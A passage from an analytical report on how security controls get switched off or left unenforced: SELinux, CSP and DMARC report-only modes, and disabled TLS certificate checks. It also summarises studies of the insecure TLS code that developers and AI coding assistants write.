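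The narrower policy gave up some protection so that administrators would leave the rest on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 administrators each run one machine, and that 70 would turn off the strict policy but only 10 would turn off the targeted one. If an intruder takes over the web server, which both policies confine, the targeted policy limits the damage on 90 machines and the strict one on 30. If a user downloads a malicious program, the targeted policy does nothing, while the strict one may help on 30 machines. Fedora's choice makes sense if most attacks arrive through network services, as they often do on servers. The case for it is weaker on desktop computers, where people install software and open files from strangers.

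The targeted policy is still Red Hat's default.

### Software vendors that require SELinux to be off

Some administrators turn SELinux off before it has blocked anything, because a software manual requires it. *SELinux Shutdown*, from the security company Kaspersky, says that customers running its email-filtering gateway on Red Hat Enterprise Linux and two related systems must disable SELinux for the gateway to work. Oracle's *Disabling SELinux* makes this a step in installing Session Monitor, followed by a restart and a check that SELinux is off. Neither page gives a reason or suggests a narrower exception.

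Web hosting companies use control panels to manage customers' websites, mail and databases. cPanel makes one of these panels, and its *Installation Guide* requires customers to disable SELinux because the panel does not work properly in enforcing mode. The panel can run with SELinux in log-only mode, but cPanel advises against that too, because it fills the logs. Each log entry probably records an action that enforcing mode would have blocked.

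Such a panel is bound to conflict with the targeted policy, because it changes the files and settings of the services that the policy restricts. It also runs on machines where confinement could be especially valuable, since one server may host the websites of many unrelated customers.

Staff of another panel, CyberPanel, responded to a user's complaint in a thread on the company's forum called *Installer script disables SELinux*. They argued that other panels also disable SELinux, that it interferes with email, backups and file access, and that it makes customers' problems much harder to diagnose. They later added that full support would require extensive policy writing. Although they first defended disabling SELinux, they later said that the installer does not actively disable it and contains an SELinux check that never runs.

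The complaint about support costs is believable. A vendor that supports SELinux has to write a policy, test each release against it and answer calls about denials. A customer who turns SELinux off saves the vendor this work but takes on the extra risk of a break-in. The vendor could write one policy for everybody. If it doesn't, each customer who wants to keep SELinux on has to write their own without knowing the product's internals.

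Cloudera takes a milder position in *SELinux*, its guidance for its data-processing software. It supports log-only mode but recommends turning SELinux off until the cluster is running. Someone then has to turn it back on after everything already works.

### How SAP HANA's requirement changed

SAP HANA is a database that large companies use for accounting and other central business records. The set-up guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 required customers to disable SELinux, according to a customer who quotes it in Red Hat's *Why SELinux has to be disabled on RHEL before installing SAP HANA*. Red Hat's *Security and SAP Solutions* confirms that the earlier advice for SAP software was to disable SELinux completely.

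In February 2022, Red Hat's engineers finished running SAP's validation tests with SELinux in enforcing mode. Red Hat reported that the database lost about 2% of its performance, which was within SAP's standards, and that SAP had then revised its SELinux recommendations for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.

SELinux still does not confine the database. Red Hat's *Configuring SELinux to exclude SAP HANA directories* explains that SAP supplies no SELinux policy for HANA. Administrators therefore turn on a switch and relabel HANA's directories so that the database can run unconfined. This is a broad exception for the most valuable program on the machine, but it is better than the old requirement because SELinux still restricts the surrounding system services, which an intruder may use to get in.

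SUSE, which sells a competing version of Linux, handles SAP products differently. According to SUSE's *Using SELinux with SAP Workloads*, SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16.0 normally starts in enforcing mode, but installing SUSE's SAP packages switches the whole machine to log-only mode, so a customer can lose enforcement without deciding to turn it off. An administrator can later return to enforcing mode for HANA. Other SAP software has to stay in log-only mode, the only mode in which it has been validated.

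### The failure of Red Hat's own client

Red Hat helps maintain SELinux and urges customers to leave it on, but in February 2024 its own Insights client failed because of SELinux. The client collects data about a customer's machine and sends it to Red Hat, which uses it to recommend fixes. The engineer who wrote the faulty change described the failure in a conference talk, stressing that this was a personal recollection, not an official account.

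Horky (2025) recalls in *The SELinux problem that cast months-long shadow* that the change was meant to fix a small annoyance. GPG, the program the client uses to check digital signatures, was leaving a directory in the administrator's home folder. Horky made the client create a temporary directory for GPG and delete it afterwards. The new directory got a label meant for the client's temporary files, and no rule let GPG's domain write there, so SELinux blocked GPG and the client crashed.

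An old setting made the crash much worse because it kept the system from restarting the client after a failure. Red Hat released the faulty code on Monday 12 February and a fix on Wednesday, but machines that had already crashed could not collect the fix because the client fetched its own updates. More engineering groups discovered the bug the following Monday. Staff then met every day for three weeks and had to pause a process that deletes the records of machines that stop reporting.

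The failure affected recent versions of Red Hat's system with SELinux enabled. Customers who had disabled SELinux against Red Hat's advice were not affected.

Neither the manual nor the automated tests had checked for SELinux denials. Horky concludes that developers who support SELinux have to develop and test with it, and that the checks should be automated because people will miss something. This is good advice, but it also shows how much Red Hat asks of other vendors. A company with SELinux specialists on staff broke its own product with a 206-line change, so a smaller vendor may reasonably fear doing the same.

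### Alarms that administrators set off

Security teams want an alert when somebody turns SELinux off, because that person may be an intruder. Elastic's ready-made detection rule *Potential Disabling of SELinux* raises a high-severity alert for the command that puts the whole system in log-only mode.

Elastic drafted the guidance that accompanies the rule with generative AI and then reviewed it. The guidance warns of false alarms, because administrators run the same command during maintenance and troubleshooting, installation scripts run it, and developers run it on test machines. A customer who follows Kaspersky's instructions would also set off the alert. Elastic suggests exceptions for known scripts, maintenance periods or particular administrators' accounts.

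These exceptions make the alarm bearable but weaken it, because an intruder who steals an exempted administrator's password can run the command unnoticed. The rule also misses anyone who edits the configuration file and restarts the machine, as Oracle and cPanel instruct customers to do. Frequent circumvention by well-meaning people therefore removes the control and also makes an attacker's removal of it look normal.

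### Whether SELinux repays its cost

Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off* comes from a blogger who had defended SELinux for years. The blogger objects mainly to depending on rules that other people write and change without warning. A program and its policy often arrive in separate updates, so a machine can break even though its owner has changed nothing. A rule made with audit2allow may solve the problem, then conflict with a new policy six months later, when nobody remembers what the rule did.

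Within about two weeks, SELinux problems stopped one of the blogger's servers from starting, caused another to send subscribers an empty newsletter, and locked the blogger out of a laptop running a test version of Fedora. The repairs took hours or days. The blogger could either study a difficult subject for a week or turn off a security feature, and turning it off seemed more sensible.

Administrators usually have more options than that. For the newsletter, the administrator could have made one domain log-only and kept the rest of the system enforcing. That would have been little help with a machine that would not start, because the administrator may not know which domain is responsible. The blogger also complains that there is nowhere to look up the policy. Tools for querying it exist, but an administrator has to learn those as well.

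In reply, *Seriously, stop disabling SELinux* introduces a website, stopdisablingselinux.com, to shame administrators who disable SELinux without finding out why it blocked something. The post also accepts that many administrators have found the benefit too small for the work, and it does not try to persuade people whose systems cannot run with SELinux. Even Red Hat says that disabling SELinux can be acceptable on a performance-sensitive system where weaker security does not matter much.

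The stronger reply is that SELinux can limit attacks that nobody has foreseen. Red Hat names two Linux kernel flaws from 2019 that SELinux could stop attackers from exploiting. One, CVE-2019-13272, could give an attacker full administrative rights, and blocking it required an extra setting as well as enforcing mode. If a flaw in a web server lets an attacker request files outside the web directory, SELinux cannot prevent every such request, but it denies access to files that the server's domain may not read.

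These examples show that the mechanism works against real flaws, but they come from a company that sells and supports SELinux, and they are not records of break-ins that it contained at particular organisations. Neither side gives a figure for how much SELinux reduces the chance of a successful attack or the damage from one, so an administrator can add up the hours lost to false denials but has to guess at the benefit.

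Whether to keep SELinux in enforcing mode probably depends on the machine. The case for it is strong on a public web server with fixed duties, which faces constant attack and runs programs that the targeted policy covers well. It was weaker for the blogger's laptop, which faced fewer attacks through network services and ran a test version of Fedora whose policy was still changing.

### How many systems run without it

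None of these manuals, posts and studies reliably measures how many Linux systems run with SELinux off. Walters relied on office conversations. After talking with some users, the maker of stopdisablingselinux.com thought that most disable it. CyberPanel's staff asserted, without giving data, that most users and hosting providers turn it off in advance. Even Red Hat's client engineers did not know how many systems the Insights failure had affected and had to work out which colleagues to ask.

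A proper count would have to sample running machines and record more than whether SELinux is on. A HANA server set up according to Red Hat's instructions runs SELinux in enforcing mode, but SELinux does not confine the database that holds the customer's accounts.

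## Log-only modes that never become enforcement

Log-only mode is meant as a temporary stage for finding false denials before they disrupt anyone's work. The administrator corrects the policy until the logs show little or no legitimate activity, then starts enforcing it. Many systems instead stay in log-only mode for years. Some are left there by accident, as probably happened with the policies that participants in the Schreuders study left unenforced, but administrators who understand the mode can also have reasons to stay in it.

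### Why waiting looks cheap

Administrators are more likely to be blamed for problems caused by enforcing a policy than for those caused by delaying it. If a company starts blocking unapproved email on a Monday and the payslips disappear, everyone knows who made the change. Few people will blame the delay if the company keeps waiting and a criminal forges its email months later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching to enforcement would cause 40 hours of repairs, and that each week without it carries a 0.5% chance of an attack that takes 400 hours to clean up. Delaying the switch by a week adds 2 hours of cleanup on average, so it looks harmless. Repeating that delay every week for a year adds 104 hours on average, and the 40 hours of repairs still have to be done. There is a 77% chance that no attack happens during that year, so the administrator will probably feel that waiting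 was right.

Administrators also can't tell from the logs when to stop logging and start enforcing. A month without logged denials doesn't show whether the policy would block a program that runs only at the end of the tax year. Another week of logging could always reveal another false denial, so an administrator guided only by caution would never set a date for enforcement.

### Content Security Policy

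Web pages often load scripts (small programs that the browser runs) from several companies. If an attacker inserts a script into a page, perhaps through a comment form, the browser may run it as though the site's owner had written it. Content Security Policy (CSP) lets the owner send browsers a list of permitted script sources. The browser refuses scripts from anywhere else, and refuses "inline" scripts, which sit directly in the page, unless the owner allows them. In CSP's report-only mode, the browser runs everything but can report each violation to an address the owner chooses.

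*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. It found 449 that had tried a report-only Content Security Policy (CSP) to restrict content. Of these, 130 (29%) went on to enforce such a policy, 86 enforced CSP only for other purposes, such as making browsers use encrypted connections, and 233 never enforced any CSP afterwards. The paper's introduction puts the last group at 251, or 56%, and *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) repeats that percentage. Both counts cover only sites that tested a policy in report-only mode, which most sites that adopted CSP never did.

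The holiday-rental site Airbnb was one of the more persistent in trying to enforce Content Security Policy (CSP). It began in report-only mode in November 2014 with 17 permitted script sources, started enforcing on 1 May 2015 and turned CSP off eight days later. It soon turned CSP back on, but until January 2018 its policy accepted scripts from any site with an encrypted connection, which gave almost no protection. Airbnb then enforced a list of specific sources for three days before withdrawing it. In March 2018, more than three years after the first test, it enforced a restricted list again and kept it. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, made 29 attempts at a working policy, then switched from enforcement to report-only mode and abandoned CSP about ten weeks later.

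Roth and colleagues point out that report-only mode can let a site "fail gracefully". An owner who learns from the reports that a policy would break the site, and so never enforces it, has used the mode properly. The archived policies don't show which owners made this decision and which forgot to enforce the policy.

Report-only policies are now a small minority. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found an ordinary CSP on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, and a report-only one on 9,979. In August 2015 the counts were 1,365 and 211. The ratio of ordinary to report-only policies therefore rose from about six to one in 2015 to about seventeen to one in 2026.

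Many of the enforced policies, however, do little about scripts. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, reports that CSP adoption rose from 18.5% to 21.9% of sites in a year, and that the most common uses are to require encrypted connections and to control which sites may embed a page. Of the policies that list script sources, 92% include the setting that permits inline scripts. Browsers ignore that setting in some newer kinds of policy, so the share that actually permits inline scripts is somewhat lower.

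Site owners have the same reason to keep this broad exception as to stay in report-only mode. Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) calls keeping it the rational choice, because removing it requires the owner to know every inline script on every page, including recent additions, and a wrong guess breaks the site. Report URI, which Helme runs, sells a service for collecting CSP reports, so it has an interest in recommending more testing, but its account of the difficulty fits Airbnb's experience.

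### DMARC and the "none" setting

Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email. Two older standards help mail servers detect this. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. DMARC builds on both by letting the owner say what receiving servers should do with a message when neither check confirms the address in its "From" line. There are three settings:

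- "none" asks for no action;
- "quarantine" asks the receiver to put the message in the junk folder;
- "reject" asks the receiver to refuse it.

DMARC set to "reject" is a default-deny control on the use of a domain's name. It can block legitimate mail if, for example, the marketing department hires a newsletter company and nobody adds that company's servers to the list of permitted senders. With the "none" setting, the domain owner can find such senders before enforcement by using DMARC to ask receiving servers to report which messages passed and failed.

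About half of the domains that use DMARC are still at "none". Besides Helme, two companies that sell DMARC services published counts in 2026, EasyDMARC in its *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* and Palisade in its *State of DMARC 2026*.

| Count | Domains with DMARC | None | Quarantine | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | about 938,000 | 56% | 44% with reject | 44% with quarantine |
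| Helme, June 2026 | 398,597 | 51.4% | 25.1% | 23.4% |
| Palisade, August 2026 | 57,691 | 36.0% | 28.4% | 35.6% |

The differences probably come mostly from which domains each count covers. All three looked at popular domains, and DMARC adoption and enforcement are much lower across the wider internet. A comparison in DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* (2026) includes a crawl of 73.3 million domains, of which 14.9% had a DMARC record and only 2.5% were at "reject".

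The large mail providers have pushed senders to adopt DMARC but not to enforce it. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to have a DMARC record, which may be set to "none". Yahoo introduced a similar rule at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, since November 2025 Gmail has delayed or rejected more of the mail that breaks its rules. Bulk senders can therefore lose mail immediately if they have no record, but a record set to "none" satisfies this requirement, and they gain nothing with Gmail by enforcing DMARC.

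EasyDMARC found valid DMARC records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and on 52.1% in early 2026. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports a jump in adoption when the rules arrived, but found that in July 2026 only 46.9% of 458,467 domains with DMARC had a policy requesting quarantine or rejection of all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

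Berezin concludes that the rules did not move domains from publishing a record to enforcing it. The falling share of domains that enforce is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If 100 domains have records and 50 enforce, and another 20 domains then join at "none", the enforcing share drops to 42% although no domain has weakened its policy. The rules may have started some owners on the way to enforcement. But more than two years after the rules took effect, a very large number of domains are still at "none", the minimum the rules allow.

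### Whether anyone reads the logs

Defenders of log-only mode argue that its records are valuable even without enforcement, because they help security staff detect attacks. For example, a criminal who forges a company's email address does not send the company a copy, so without DMARC reports the company may never learn of the forgery. The argument holds only if somebody collects the records, reads them and acts on them.

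A large share of domains with DMARC request no reports, so their owners have none to read. Berezin found that the most common record, on 58,064 domains, contains only the "none" setting, which does not block forged mail, and gives no address for reports. Another 32,682 domains publish the same text without its final semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of the domains with DMARC in that count. Palisade likewise found that 20.5% of domains with DMARC request no summary reports.

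*You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and broader study, found even less reporting. It examined every domain under .com, .net, .org and Sweden's .se, and found that 49% of those with DMARC records asked for reports. Of the domains that asked, 70% had them sent to an outside domain, often one run by a company that analyses them, but 26% of these had a configuration error that prevented the reports from arriving.

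Reports that do arrive take work to use. Google's *About DMARC reports* warns that they are hard to read in raw form and that a domain can receive hundreds a day, and it suggests that owners consider paying a specialist. In a comment on Berezin's article, Sean Kamath, who runs two small mail servers for family, described considering a move to "quarantine" but fearing it would worsen existing delivery problems. Kamath had no time to process the reports that might have settled the question. Berezin replied that free software could handle them after an evening's work.

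CSP owners collect even fewer records. Helme found that only 4.8% of ordinary policies configure browsers to report violations. The share of owners who read the reports must be smaller still, because these counts measure only whether reports could reach somebody.

Even someone who reads the logs carefully usually learns of an attack after it has happened. Receiving servers normally send DMARC summaries once a day, by which time the forged messages are in people's inboxes. The summaries can still help a company warn its customers, so monitored logs are worth having. But SELinux and DMARC can both keep records while they enforce, so the need for logs is a poor reason to avoid enforcement.

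### Exadata's new default

Exadata, Oracle's line of database servers, used to ship with SELinux disabled. In 2025 Oracle made log-only mode the default for new installations from release 25.2, and in August it did the same for new installations of two older release series.

Log-only mode is an improvement because it keeps files labelled, which makes it much easier to turn enforcement on later. Oracle also supplies a policy written for Exadata and its database, so customers do not have to write one from scratch and can switch to enforcing mode with one command and a restart.

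Oracle's *Stronger Security with SELinux Enabled by Default* presents log-only mode as an easy way to start and as preparation for enforcement, but it gives no date for enforcement and no test of when a machine is ready. Each customer's administrator has to decide when to switch, and would get the blame if enforcement stopped the company's main database. Machines upgraded from an earlier release keep their old setting, so many will presumably still have SELinux disabled.

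An outside audit may not add any pressure to turn on enforcement. A compliance check from the monitoring company Datadog, *Ensure SELinux is Not Disabled*, accepts either enforcing or log-only mode, so an administrator can pass without blocking anything, as with Gmail's rule. If SELinux is off, Datadog's automatic repair turns on log-only mode to avoid disruption, though its instructions strongly recommend enforcement afterwards. Most Exadata customers will probably stay in log-only mode unless Oracle changes the default again.

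### How Android reached enforcement

Android, like Exadata, started in log-only mode, and its developers completed the move to enforcement in three releases. Smalley (2014) described the early stages in a conference talk, and the Android Open Source Project documents the last one.

| Version | Released | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2012 | Disabled |
| 4.3 | 2013 | Log-only for everything |
| 4.4 | 2013 | Enforcing for four important system services, log-only for the rest |
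| 5.0 | 2014 | Enforcing for everything, more than 60 domains |

SELinux can make individual domains log-only, so when a problem in one service was hard to fix, the developers had no reason to stop enforcing policy on the rest of the system.

Phone manufacturers add their own hardware and services, so they have to repeat part of this work for each new device. The Android Open Source Project's *Write SELinux policy* calls two weeks a reasonable time to keep a whole device in log-only mode. It advises manufacturers to deal with most of the denials, switch to enforcing, and fix the remaining problems as they appear. Services that still cause trouble may go back to log-only mode for a while. The guide recommends enforcing early so that a manufacturer's own staff find false denials during testing, before customers do.

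Manufacturers were still under pressure to stop denials, and some responded by adding broad exceptions. According to the guide, a manufacturer's additions should make up 5–10% of a device's policy, but on two devices they made up 40% and 50%. Many of the extra rules probably came from audit2allow, the tool that turns logged denials into permissions. A rewrite removed much of the excess without removing any of the phones' functions, so the manufacturers had been enforcing far looser policies than they needed.

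### The US government's DMARC deadline

On 16 October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC. The order, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, now sits on the website of the department's cybersecurity agency. It treated "none" as a temporary stage and set a date for leaving it:

- within 30 days, each agency had to submit a plan;
- within 90 days, its domains had to be at "none" or stricter, with an address for reports;
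- within a year, they had to be at "reject".

Agencies also had to report their progress every 30 days until they finished, and the department checked it by scanning their domains.

Under 10% of federal domains were at "reject" when the order came out, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), which gives counts by the email-security company Agari. eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* puts the share at 15% in January 2018. On 15 October, the day before the deadline, 851 of 1,144 domains (74%) were at "reject" and only 111 were still at "none".

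Agari's list also contains a rough comparison group, because the order exempted national security systems and some systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency and two other intelligence entries had 65 domains on the list, none of them at "reject". Without those domains, the share at "reject" rises to 79%. The contrast suggests that the deadline mattered, although these organisations differ from civilian agencies in other ways and the order may have covered some of their domains.

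Other figures make the result less impressive. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* checked a list of 1,311 domains for SPF as well as DMARC and found 60.5% compliant. Many of the successes were also easy, since MediaPost's *U.S. Agencies Comply As DMARC Email Deadline Nears* reports that 60% of the federal domains at "reject" were "defensive" ones that send no mail, so rejecting everything in their name could not block a legitimate message. If that share still held in mid-October, about 340 domains that sent mail had reached "reject". About 250 others were at "none" or had no record, which would put the success rate for the difficult domains at a little under 60%.

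The deadline was also flexible, since an agency that missed it could comply by submitting a plan, according to eWeek. Agencies kept improving afterwards. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that federal DMARC adoption passed 91% within eighteen months and eventually 99%, though these figures may include domains at weaker settings.

### Why these two moves succeeded

In both cases, an organisation with authority over the whole change decided to end log-only mode. Android's developers controlled what each release enforced, and Homeland Security could set agencies a deadline. A single administrator who switches a company to enforcement has to defend that choice against every complaint, but a federal administrator in 2018 could say that the order required it.

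Both also let people see how much work was left. Android's developers had a list of domains and a log of denials for each. Agencies received reports on their failing mail, and outsiders could count the domains that had not reached "reject", because DMARC records are public. Delays were therefore visible, unlike those of an Exadata customer whose machine passes its audit in log-only mode.

Both cases succeeded, so they cannot show how often deadlines fail. They also had advantages that other organisations may lack. Android's manufacturers could find many false denials before they sold a phone, and a large share of federal domains sent no mail. Airbnb had to make its corrections on a live website whose scripts kept changing. A deadline would have forced Airbnb to enforce a policy sooner, but possibly only one like the policy it enforced until 2018, which let almost any script through.

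## Disabled TLS certificate checks and copied fixes

When a developer turns off a security check inside a program, everyone who installs the program loses that protection, and most will never find out. An administrator who leaves a server in log-only mode weakens only one organisation's protection and can restore it later. Developers have often turned off the check that an encrypted connection leads to the right server, usually to get past an error and sometimes with code copied from a forum. Browser makers, by contrast, have gradually made the same check harder to skip.

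### What a program checks

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the successor to SSL, is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". Encryption alone does not tell a program who is at the other end, so the server presents a certificate, a digital document that ties its name to a cryptographic key. In 2012 Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, set out the main things a program should check:

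- The chain: a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for servers, must have signed the certificate. A higher authority may vouch for that one, and the chain has to end at a "root" authority that the program already trusts.
- The host name: the name on the certificate must match the server the program meant to reach.
- The expiry date: no certificate in the chain may be out of date.

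A program should refuse to connect if any TLS certificate check fails. This is a default-deny control, and its policy is mainly the list of trusted root certificates. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) reports 138 trusted roots on Android phones.

Suppose a criminal runs the Wi-Fi in a café and redirects a banking app to another server. The criminal cannot use the bank's certificate without the bank's secret key, but can make a false one in the bank's name, which the chain check rejects, or get a genuine one for a different domain, which the host name check rejects. If the app skips either check, the criminal can use the corresponding certificate to pass messages between the app and the real bank, and read or change everything in them, including the password.

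Disabling certificate checks leaves the connection encrypted, which can mislead even technically skilled people. In *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013), one developer said that a network monitoring tool had shown only encrypted data, so there seemed to be no problem. But the tool only observed the traffic passively, whereas an interceptor who gets the app to accept a false certificate has the key to decrypt the data.

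### A one-line fix that ships

Suppose a developer is writing a Python program that sends customers' orders to a shop's server.

1. The test server has a self-signed certificate, which no authority has vouched for, so the program refuses to connect. This is a false denial, because the developer set up the server and knows it is the right one.
2. The developer searches for the error message and finds an answer that says to add `verify=False` to the request. The error disappears.
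3. At release, the developer replaces the test server's address with the real one and forgets about the extra setting. The real server has a valid certificate, so the program works and passes every test.
4. A customer uses the program on a hostile network. It accepts the interceptor's certificate and sends the order and card number.

The developer could instead have saved the test server's certificate in a file and written `verify="test-server.pem"`. This is also one line, though the developer has to get the certificate and make sure it carries the server's name. The main difference is that if this line ships by mistake, the program rejects the real server because it trusts only the test certificate. The first order then fails, and somebody fixes the program that day. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured default-deny for this reason.

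A team with several test servers can create its own certificate authority and add it to the trust store (the list of trusted root certificates) on each developer's machine. Developers then don't have to change the program and remember to change it back. The machines will accept any certificate the test authority signs, possibly for any website, so the team has to guard the authority's key. Georgiev and colleagues recommend using a separate, temporary trust store for testing, which limits this risk.

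### Why developers turned the checks off

Georgiev and colleagues tested software on Linux, Windows, Android and iPhones by presenting it with certificates it should have rejected. Amazon and PayPal payment libraries, several online shopping carts and the Android app of the large US bank Chase all accepted them.

Some of these failures were accidents. An Amazon library was meant to turn on the host name check, but its code set the option to "true" instead of 2. The software treated "true" as 1, which turned the check off. Other failures were deliberate. The Chase app replaced Android's standard check with code that checked, at most, the expiry date. Georgiev and colleagues suspected that this was a temporary measure from development. Only the deliberate cases are circumvention, although both kinds left customers equally exposed. Georgiev and colleagues chose which programs to examine, so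 their results do not show how common either kind was.

In 2012, Fahl and colleagues scanned the code of 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 1,074 (8%) contained code that accepted every certificate or every host name. The security researcher Jon Oberheide warned in Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations* that such code may run only while a developer is testing. For their 2013 paper, Fahl and colleagues could not scan iPhone apps' code in bulk, so they attacked the apps' live connections, which reveals only flaws in code that runs. Of the 697 apps that used encryption, 98 (14%) leaked sensitive information. Apple reviewed every app before selling it, but this had not stopped the problem.

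Fahl and colleagues then contacted 78 developers of vulnerable Android and iPhone apps, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had turned the checks off to use test servers with self-signed certificates and had forgotten to turn them back on. Others used self-signed certificates on their real servers because such certificates were free. One developer's app connected to people's blogs, some of which had self-signed certificates. Android offered no ready-made warning for such cases, so it was easier to accept every certificate, which removed the protection from all of the app's users, including those whose blogs didn't use self-signed certificates.

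The 14 interviewed developers generally cared about security, and 10 accepted help. Three months after the first warning, 21 of the 78 developers had fixed their apps, 51 had not, and six apps were no longer available. Nine of the 14 interviewed developers had fixed theirs, compared with 12 of the other 64. This suggests that personal help works much better than a warning, though developers who agree to an interview may be keener to fix their apps.

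### Copied answers

Fahl and colleagues searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for ways to accept all certificates. Most answers explained how to turn the checks off without mentioning the danger, and the discussions had more than 30,000 views. Three discussions of certificate pinning, which makes the checks stricter by accepting only particular certificates, had fewer than 600 views in total.

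Acar and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of such advice in *You Get Where You're Looking For*. They gave 54 Android developers programming tasks and assigned each to use only Stack Overflow, only Google's official documentation, only books, or any source. The Stack Overflow group wrote less secure code than the groups with documentation or books. Only 17% of the 139 discussions that participants opened contained secure code. However, the Stack Overflow group wrote more working code than the documentation group, so a developer with a deadline has a sensible reason to prefer the forum.

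In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues report that 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps contained security-related code matching examples on Stack Overflow, and that 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure example. Unsafe TLS code was the most common kind of insecure code. Oltrogge and colleagues point out that Fischer's team could not establish that developers had copied the code directly from Stack Overflow, since some may have found it on a blog that the forum's users had also copied.

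### Android's safer settings

In 2016 Google gave Android developers a way to change certificate checks in a settings file instead of in code. One section of the file is for test certificates and works only in test versions of an app, which Google's app store does not accept, so a developer who forgets to remove it does no harm. Fahl and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2013. In 2018, Android 9 also began to block unencrypted connections unless the developer expressly allowed them.

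Oltrogge and colleagues collected 1,335,322 free apps from Google Play and found customised settings files in 99,212. Of those 99,212 apps, 88.87% had weakened Android's defaults. Most had re-enabled unencrypted connections, which exposes data to anyone listening on the network, even without a false certificate. At least 8,935 apps did this for servers that also offered encryption, so the exception was unnecessary. Only 663 apps used the file for certificate pinning.

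The 88.87% figure covers only the roughly 7% of Android apps that had such a file. Developers who are happy with the defaults have little reason to write one, so the figure mostly shows what developers want when they change the defaults. An older setting that could also weaken the defaults was even more popular than the file, and 174,369 apps built for Android 9 or later used it to allow unencrypted connections to every server.

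Some of these exceptions exposed passwords. Oltrogge and colleagues examined 20 apps that allowed unencrypted connections and were likely to handle sensitive data. Eleven used such connections, and all eleven sent login details over them.

Copying is easier to trace in these files. The manual for MoPub, an advertising library, included instructions for developers to allow unencrypted connections everywhere, much as some vendors' manuals include instructions to disable SELinux. MoPub's sample settings required encryption only for example.com, a placeholder address that apps had no reason to contact. Oltrogge and colleagues found the sample unchanged in 1,609 apps.

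### Recent counts

The most recent large count is in *Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested popular apps from Google Play and AppChina, a Chinese app store, in versions available in March 2025. Software pressed buttons in each app at random while the researchers intercepted the app's connections with false certificates.

| Study | Apps examined | Method | Share with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
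| Fahl and colleagues, 2012 | 13,500 Android | Code scan | 8% |
| Fahl and colleagues, 2013 | 697 iPhone | Live attack | 14% |
| Oltrogge and colleagues, 2020 | 15,000 Android | Code scan | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 17,512 from Google Play | Live attack | 3.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 19,837 from AppChina | Live attack | 39.4% |

These figures do not form a trend, because a code scan can count code that never runs, while a live attack misses any connection the app does not open during the test. In a trial by Yang and colleagues, random button-pressing found between 58% and 74% of the vulnerable apps that human testers had found, so the true shares in 2025 were probably somewhat higher.

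The gap between the two stores is too large for this to explain. Google Play requires new apps and updates to adopt the safer defaults of recent Android versions, and since 2016 its policy has been to block apps with the worst certificate code. These rules may well have helped, although when Oltrogge and colleagues submitted vulnerable apps, the store caught only simple cases. The stores also carry different kinds of apps, and the Google Play sample had many more games.

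Yang and colleagues examined 100 popular vulnerable apps by hand. They could intercept login connections in 39 of them and payment connections in 13. They also followed 100 vulnerable apps through up to five years of releases. The median app was vulnerable for 1,384 days, and only 13 were fixed.

Pourali, Yu and colleagues found in *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* that code in Android apps often replaces the default certificate check for the whole app with a faulty one or none at all. A library that does this to make its own connections work can also remove the check from connections that the app's developer set up correctly. Developers may not know about the flaw, because 41% of the cases came from other companies' libraries.

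### What AI coding assistants write

Many developers now ask an AI assistant instead of searching a forum. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes a question from a programmer whose web addresses had stray characters at the end and whose code contained `verify=False`. None of the tested AI models' answers mentioned that this setting was dangerous, so the programmer could have fixed the addresses and left the security hole in place.

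In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one of which was to open a TLS connection. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot and the other without AI. Copilot helped them write working code but did not make the code significantly more secure. Two developers without AI and one with Copilot wrote code that accepted every certificate. The researchers had said they would assess security, but only two developers mentioned it in their requests to Copilot.

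*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models without human developers on 12 Java security tasks, three of them about TLS. Among the programs that compiled and used the required tools, 58.5% of those from Llama 3.3, an older open model, and 36.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained security mistakes. These rates include other mistakes, such as weak passwords and poor encryption, so the share with certificate checks turned off must be lower. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off and may do better with it on.

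Better instructions helped a great deal. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 short descriptions of common mistakes, they found none of those mistakes in 1,016 working programs. This test was easier than ordinary development because the descriptions covered the same mistakes the researchers looked for.

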